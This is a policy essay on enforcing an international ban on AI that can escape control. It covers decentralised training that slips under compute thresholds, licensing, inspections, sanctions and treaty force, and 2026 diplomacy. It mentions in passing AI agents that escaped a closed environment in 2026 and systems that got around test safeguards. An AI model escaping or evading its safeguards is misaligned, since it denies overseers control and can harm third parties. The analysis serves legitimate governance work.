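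The larger figures overstate what the developer would get. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would produce a model only as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. The simulation also relies on experiments with no more than 16 sites, and assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of words of good training text. The estimate for MIRI's limit is much firmer, because that limit is only twice the size of a run Covenant AI has already done.

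Further training of existing models may be the more urgent concern for a breakout ban. In reinforcement learning, separate machines can attempt practice problems with little communication, so this stage suits scattered computers better than training from scratch does. A network could start from an open-weight model that is already good at hacking and try to improve it. An outside test found that INTELLECT-2 did slightly worse than the model it started from, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much reinforcement learning can improve a model when a capable company does it.

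### Whom the law would hold responsible

A compute threshold works best when one company owns the data centre and trains the model in it. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, so each did less than 7 × 10^21 operations on average. That is below even the 10^22 operations at which MIRI would start to monitor a training run, although the whole run used almost 50 times that amount.

Legislators can deal with part of this by counting the whole run, wherever it takes place. Deciding who should apply for permission is harder. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, a single organisation coordinates several sites, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre. That organisation is an obvious licence holder, and its sites are usually large enough for the authorities to know about anyway. In the other, members of the public contribute computing power and nobody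 is in overall charge.

The second case raises several legal problems. A contributor with eight chips may not know how large the run is or what the model will be able to do. Contributors may live in dozens of countries, some of which have no ban. Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join without approval. It identified participants only by numbers on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and those numbers can pass from one owner to another. If a court shut down one site, another could replace it and the run would continue.

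However, no large run has yet been leaderless. Covenant AI, a company whose staff put their names to the report, chose the model design and the data. Software called a validator scored the contributions and selected which to include, and participants exchanged their changes through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company. A court could have given orders to either company. According to BlockEden.xyz, Covenant's team later left the network and dismissed its decentralisation as "theatre".

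The organiser doesn't have to be a company, though. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes one person starting a training run on 128 strangers' machines in five minutes. The model had only three billion weights, but a licensing system designed for large firms would have trouble with organisers like this.

For now, training a dangerous model takes expensive specialised chips, which governments can regulate without controlling all other computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an opposing argument by Mueller that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over networked computers. That would be true if home computers could train dangerous models.

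### Rules for small and linked sites

The simplest response is to lower the size at which a site must register. A standard Covenant site had eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s, which is enough that MIRI's draft agreement would have required it to move its chips into a monitored facility. The sites behind INTELLECT-1 had eight H100s each and would have been exempt. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence only for about 100 H100s or more, so it would not have covered either group of sites.

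Lowering MIRI's threshold from 16 chips to fewer than eight would cover every standard AI server, including those in hospitals and small companies. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, warns that lower limits would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

Rahman suggests limiting memory as well as speed. In DiLoCo each site has to hold a full copy of the model, so a site with less memory can train only a smaller one. Rahman would require sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, to register. This would cut the largest model an unregistered site could train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion, and raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 run by roughly half. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, so it would stay exempt.

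That is a useful gain from a small change in the rules, but it makes violations more expensive rather than preventing them. Some developers also split a model between sites so that no site has to hold all of it. The start-up Pluralis has trained a model of about eight billion weights this way. Splitting a large model requires more communication between sites and lowers the model's quality, so the memory limit would still make violations harder.

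Another approach is to treat linked sites as one, as the US rule of November 2026 does for data centres that share work. Such a rule is easy to write, but inspectors would have to prove the link. Sites that exchange model updates only every 20 minutes don't need unusual internet connections, and most traffic is encrypted. Rahman therefore expects little from monitoring internet traffic, even against private groups. The table gives Rahman's ratings of six measures, which are one researcher's judgement and not test results.

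| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections for sites | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
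| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Business records are a better way to find links than internet traffic. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and share the results, so that a regulator could total what one customer rents from several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting a run between providers to splitting up bank transactions to evade money-laundering rules. American law makes such splitting of transactions a crime even if the money was earned legally, and an AI law could do the same for splitting up computing. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent, which would be easier against an organiser than against someone who had lent out a server.

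Scattered projects also need more chips than a single data centre for the same result, so more chips would be missing from a registry. People have to buy, install and repair equipment at every site, and any of them could report the project. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes a similar scheme for illegal training. Once inspectors find one site, its records may lead them to others. They would need to visit all the suspected sites at once, because a run can continue after losing a few.

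### Organisers, software and research

Governments could require a run's coordinators to register it, keep a total of its computing and stop before the threshold. Coordinators would include anyone who starts a run, publishes its software or decides which contributions count. This would suit companies like Covenant AI and Prime Intellect, which have investors and named staff. Scher lists Prime Intellect among established organisations that generally obey the law. Governments could also forbid paying contributors to a banned run. Covenant's participants earned rewards through the Bittensor blockchain, and fewer people would lend expensive chips for nothing. Neither rule would reach an anonymous organiser in a country without a ban.

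Duties on websites that host code would probably achieve less. A host could remove a project's software after an official order, which would disrupt a training run that depended on frequent updates. But the DiLoCo paper sets out the whole method in 15 lines, and a competent engineer could rewrite the program. The software also has legitimate uses. Large companies use such methods to cope with broken chips and make use of older ones, and hospitals could use them to train a shared model without sending patient records to one another. American courts have treated source code as protected speech, so a broad duty to remove it would face a legal challenge.

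MIRI's restrictions on research go further and could cover the training methods themselves. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) helps to explain why. It notes that regulators rely on concentrated computing power, and describes its method as attacking "this bottleneck directly".

The restriction would come too late for the basic methods, since DiLoCo has been public since 2023 and Covenant AI has published its model and a detailed account of the run. It could still have some effect because nobody has publicly shown that hundreds of sites can train a leading model together. If open research stopped now, a secret group would have to solve the remaining problems itself. The loss would be large for people who see these networks as a counterweight to a few dominant companies. Kryś and colleagues take that benefit seriously but don't say whether decentralised AI is good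 overall. A government could reduce the loss by restricting only large experiments, which are also the easiest to find.

### Public networks and private ones

A network that recruits strangers has to advertise. Covenant AI announced its run, and anyone could count the participants on the blockchain during training. Every full participant in a DiLoCo-style run receives the current weights each round, so an investigator who joined as one could test the model long before it was finished, which regulators can rarely do even with companies that cooperate.

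The same openness means that every participant leaves with a copy of the model. If the authorities acted only at the end of a run, dozens of strangers would already have the weights. The authorities would therefore need the power to stop a run early, while the model was still too weak to be dangerous.

A government that wanted to break the rules could link its own sites through its own cables and staff them with people it trusted, instead of relying on strangers. It could also use a few medium-sized sites, which lose much less efficiency than thousands of small ones. Companies may soon link sites openly on a far larger scale to get around electricity shortages. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a single training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, using 10 gigawatts in total.

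Most of the rules described here would be weak against a state, as Rahman's ratings reflect. A state can ignore the duties placed on coordinators, write its own software and punish whistleblowers. It would still need chips, and more of them if they were spread out. Chip tracking is therefore the most useful measure against both states and private networks, but it depends on other governments being able to count the chips a state makes or imports.

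## What can be done about countries that stay outside or cheat?

A ban on AI that can escape binds only the countries that join it, so those that stay outside may lawfully build what members have given up. Members may also cheat. Other governments could respond with anything from financial rewards to air strikes, but the harsher responses are dangerous themselves, and the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, are also the hardest to pressure.

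### Why a government might refuse

Suppose every government would prefer that nobody build AI that can escape, but each fears being the only one to hold back. The scores below illustrate how such a government might rank the outcomes, with 3 as the best.

| The government's choice | If its rival abstains | If its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

A government that is sure whether its rival will abstain or build should do the same, but most governments would be unsure. If *p* is the chance that the rival abstains, abstaining is worth 3*p* on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so abstaining is better only when *p* is above one half. Two governments that both want a ban can therefore fail to get one because neither trusts the other enough, and inspections help by raising *p*.

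Inspections are much less effective if a government prizes being the only one with such an AI. Suppose it values building alone at 4 instead of 2. Building is then worth 1 + 3*p* and holding back only 3*p*, so building is better however much it trusts its rival. Much of the argument over whether a ban is possible depends on how highly governments value building alone. MIRI's researchers would set that value near zero, because they think nobody could control a superintelligence, including the country that built it. Governments have more ordinary reasons to want a model that can merely escape. The skills involved are useful to spies and armed forces, and much of the damage from an escape might fall on other countries.

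Penalties can make up for missing trust. If a government that builds loses *c* points in trade or chips, the trust it needs to hold back in the original table falls from one half to (1 − *c*)/2, so a penalty of half a point lowers it to 25%. Deterring a government that values sole possession at 4 would take an expected penalty of more than one point. If that government thought it had a 40% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 points.

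The most promising such penalty is cutting off chip imports. A country that imports all its AI chips would lose its future supply by staying out, while one that makes its own would lose much less. Most countries import all of theirs, so if the few governments with power over chip production agreed on a ban, most others would have a strong reason to join.

### Developers who move abroad

A company that was refused a licence at home, or whose executives faced prison there, could set up in a country outside the agreement. Some governments might welcome it for the jobs and taxes, as some small states already register foreign ships under looser rules. The company could copy its model weights there in hours and persuade at least some of its staff to follow. Chips would be the main obstacle, because a large data centre needs thousands of them and member countries could refuse to sell them.

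This makes relocation a poor way to train a large new model, but it would still work well for running a finished one, which may need only a single server. Members would therefore need to secure the weights of banned models before announcing the ban, or at least before it took effect.

They could also make it a crime for their citizens and companies to do banned work anywhere in the world, as American law does with bribing foreign officials. Foreign staff would be out of reach unless they travelled. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, also suggests shutting companies out of any market whose basic safety requirements they can't meet. That would hurt a company that sells mainly to members, but would hardly affect one funded by its new host government.

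### Would China enforce the rules at home?

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent enough from politicians to stop training runs, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. China has no such regulators. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party, and officials or well-connected companies can press them to ignore violations. The two agencies that lead on AI, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, enforce their rules unevenly, in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities. A regulator might start by overlooking an under-reported training run and end up covering for a company that was close to building superintelligence.

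Political control can also make enforcement faster. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted what would have been a record stock market listing by Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was to begin. This is good evidence that Chinese regulation follows politics, but it also suggests that China could stop an AI company very quickly if its leaders wanted to.

A treaty could therefore require competent regulators whose work outsiders can check, without requiring them to be independent. China's civil nuclear industry offers a model. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work there alongside two Chinese bodies, both inside Party-led ministries, and the industry has a good record. But AI inspectors would have a much more sensitive job. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows China to have nuclear weapons, so the nuclear inspectors visit only civil sites that China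 has offered and aren't looking for a hidden weapons programme.

Local officials are another weak point, because the central government rewards them for growth and investment. After China adopted a plan against air pollution in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Provinces now value AI companies and data centres in a similar way, such as iFlytek in Anhui and the large cloud computing centres in Guizhou. National or international inspectors would need to be able to bypass provincial governments. Their presence could be easier to accept if, under a treaty, they also brought equipment and training, which would give them a reason to be on site without accusing anyone.

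Chinese companies might also evade the rules. Western licensing systems rely on firms to police themselves through compliance staff and review boards, which have less power in many Chinese firms. The retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors' apps, and its internal oversight was too weak to stop this. Chip-level checks and verified training records would depend less on a company's honesty, but Chinese chipmakers and data centre operators would have to install them. The Party committees inside technology firms could also report violations, though presumably only while the Party wanted firms to follow the rules.

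China's national government could also change its mind, because the country will have less to lose by leaving an agreement as it learns to make better chips. *A Narrow Path* deals with states that defect only in its second phase, after the national rules are in place. A sounder plan would from the beginning offer China reasons to stay, such as a leading role in joint research, access to foreign markets, advanced chips with built-in safeguards and a share of the profits from safe AI.

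American chips may already be losing their appeal to China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that China had ordered few while it built up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind". If so, the threat of withholding chips will still matter for some time. But the weak orders suggest that China would accept worse chips to avoid depending on a rival, so an offer to sell it better ones might not win much cooperation.

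### The same questions for the United States

American regulators are not clearly more independent. ControlAI would give the job to a small testing body inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. Bessent played down a disagreement with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions by saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions." A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether such officials would shut down a company the president favoured.

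American states compete for data centres with tax breaks, much as Chinese provinces do, but federal agencies can enforce federal law without a state's help. Independent courts and newspapers make large violations harder to keep secret, though the courts can also delay enforcement for years while a company appeals. The escape of July 2026 happened at an American company, which took 54 days to raise the alarm even though it apparently wasn't trying to deceive a regulator.

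The United States is at least as likely as China to stay out or leave. It has the leading AI companies and designs the best chips, so it would give up the most by joining and is hard to punish for refusing. China's best means of pressure is probably its dominance in rare-earth metals, which many electronic and military products need. Joining a treaty would also require the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could later withdraw without a Senate vote, and a twenty-year ban would span five presidential elections. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

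### What earlier bans achieved

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a ban has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme after the treaty took effect in 1975, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian medical work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials who suspected otherwise had no right to inspect. Western governments learned the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

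This is discouraging for plans that rely on whistleblowers. If the programme employed 10,000 people on average, which is probably too low, and each had a 1% chance each year of reporting it, about 1,400 would have done so by 1989. An AI project in a more open country would be more likely to leak, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel and faced terrible punishment for leaking. But a determined police state can evidently keep a very large secret for more than a decade.

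The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel, three of the four that acquired them outside the treaty's terms, never joined, so they did not violate it. South Africa gave up its bombs and joined in 1991.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and cheated. In 1992, international inspectors found inconsistencies in its plutonium records. Using intelligence from other countries, they demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the cheating 14 years before the test, but neither negotiations nor sanctions stopped the weapons program permanently.

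No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its power to demand an inspection of another member, even after investigators concluded that Syria, which joined in 2013, was still carrying out chemical attacks. A country that demands one risks exposing its informants, prompting a demand to inspect its own sites, and being embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* copies this power but makes it harder to use. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In MIRI's version, a majority of the council must vote for it, and the accused country must approve the inspectors. The draft still requires access within 24 hours and allows up to 20 such visits a year in each country. The system might work better if inspectors also chose some sites at random, so that a visit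 wouldn't amount to an accusation.

AI differs from these weapons in ways that help and hurt a ban. Chip production is far more concentrated than production of equipment for growing germs, so members have more control over supplies. But a country can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model the way South Africa could account for its uranium. Unlike anthrax, AI also earns a great deal of money. And a covert AI project might need only a few months to build a banned system, whereas North Korea took 14 years to test a nuclear weapon after inspectors caught it cheating.

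A breakout ban could also tolerate more failures than a treaty against superintelligence. If MIRI is right that even one failure of such a treaty is too many, four in half a century would be a disaster. The escapes of 2026 did limited damage, so a breakout ban with the same record could still be worth having.

### Benefits, chips and sanctions

The mildest response is to reward membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with civil nuclear power, and an AI agreement could promise medical models or cheap computing. Members should probably share these as services they can withdraw, since a country that received a model's weights could keep using the model after it left. The offer would attract poorer countries most and would do little to persuade a government that expected to build better AI itself.

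Members could then deny non-parties chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing. MIRI's draft reserves the relevant chips and machines for members. An excluded country would still have the chips it already owns, and American export controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Exclusion also gives a country a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeded, members would lose their main penalty.

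Wider sanctions could cover trade, bank accounts and travel. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, so economic pressure can work. But those sanctions had begun almost nine years earlier, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite being under similar ones since 2006. The UN Security Council can't impose sanctions on the United States or China, because each can veto them. Other countries could act without the council, though few could afford to stop trading with either.

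### When MIRI's draft would allow force

Under the draft treaty, a member accused of cheating by another member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask the treaty's executive council for an inspection. The council can order more monitoring, make the violator surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

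The drafters acknowledge that even this process may be too slow. It allows five days for an explanation, one for the council to seek consensus and one to open the site. In that week, 10,000 H100s could do 2.4 × 10^24 operations, more than twice MIRI's training limit.

Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them against another member or a non-party if it has credible evidence of a banned project and the action is necessary and proportionate. It must try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in an emergency. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seize territory or try to overthrow the government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

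MIRI's drafters argue that countries will attack dangerous projects whether or not a treaty mentions such attacks, so clear rules would strengthen deterrence and reduce abuse. They cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built and that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. These cases show that states use force against weapons programmes, but they are weaker evidence that force works. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger programme in secret.

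The rules let each member judge its own evidence before attacking, and they provide for a review only afterwards. They also cover surprisingly small projects, because any unauthorised training above MIRI's limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and 1,000 H100s could pass that limit in a month. The proportionality requirement should rule out a missile strike on a site that small, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether a strike was proportionate.

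A country that has not joined the treaty would not be bound by its terms, including the members' promise not to retaliate, and would keep its right to defend itself. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is very different from an armed attack. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Charter permits striking first.

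### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. It was written by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the training-data supplier Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that threatens them by trying to dominate the world through AI, and they think this prospect should deter such attempts. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear war it could not survive.

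A worried government would first spy on the project. It might then secretly sabotage a training run, openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the site. The paper's proposals for keeping this arrangement stable include telling rivals in advance how a conflict would escalate, building large data centres far from cities, and letting each side see more of what the other is doing.

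Unlike a treaty, such threats can reach a country that would never sign anything. But they work only if the rival can see the project. Supporters can reply that a bid for superintelligence would probably need an enormous data centre, which satellites can find, and that spies already target the companies involved. That is a fair answer for superintelligence, but escape takes far less hardware and has no outward sign. OpenAI's own staff needed weeks to notice that agents had left a closed environment, so a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to know sooner.

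An attack could also start a war between nuclear powers. The targeted data centre might also serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, and a government whose computers suddenly failed might think an invasion was about to begin. Advocates of deterrence answer that states have hacked and sabotaged one another for decades without a major war, and that an attacker can start with limited damage. But limited, deniable damage is a weak warning, because engineers may take it for an ordinary fault, repair it and carry on.

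An attack could also hit the wrong target. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Suppose one in twenty suspected AI sites is doing banned work, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 80% of those but wrongly accuse 10% of the innocent ones. About 70% of the sites they accuse would be innocent. Inspecting a site before attacking it would prevent many of these mistakes, but a country that hasn't joined the treaty doesn't have to let inspectors in.

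Sabotage and bombing are also badly suited to enforcing a breakout ban. They can delay a training run, but they can't remove a finished model if somebody has kept a copy elsewhere. Governments would also have trouble justifying an attack over a model no better at escaping than those American companies were already running in 2026. The threat of force may help discourage a race to superintelligence, but chip denial and economic pressure are more credible against AI that can merely escape, because governments might actually use them.

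### Diplomacy in late 2026

No country has agreed to a breakout ban, but the incidents of 2026 brought the subject to heads of government. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. The appeal referred to AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in their tests. The signatories wanted compulsory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

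In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's office listed 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the Netherlands, as signatories at the appeal's launch, though other counts differ slightly. Neither the United States nor China appears to have signed. The Dutch signature could matter more than the country's size suggests, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to manufacture chips. The appeal doesn't commit anyone to withhold those machines.

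It came at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders. According to Aguirre's think tank, the Future of Life Institute, a UN-backed scientific panel warned the same day that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI the next day, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

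Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached a narrower agreement when they met at the White House that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

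The incident channel could be useful even without a ban. If a model escaped from a laboratory in one country and broke into computers in the other, a quick warning might keep the victim from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the sender would have to know about the escape first, and in July the victim knew before OpenAI did.

When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Xi's statement sounds closer to supporting a ban than Trump's, but it doesn't commit China to inspections or limits on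 computing power.

Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. That rule governs how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to build models that can escape. He added that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. In the payoff table's terms, he was arguing that the US should build because China will.

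Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariffs to be on the agenda. Governments will almost certainly miss the end-of-2026 deadline that the campaign for AI red lines proposed.
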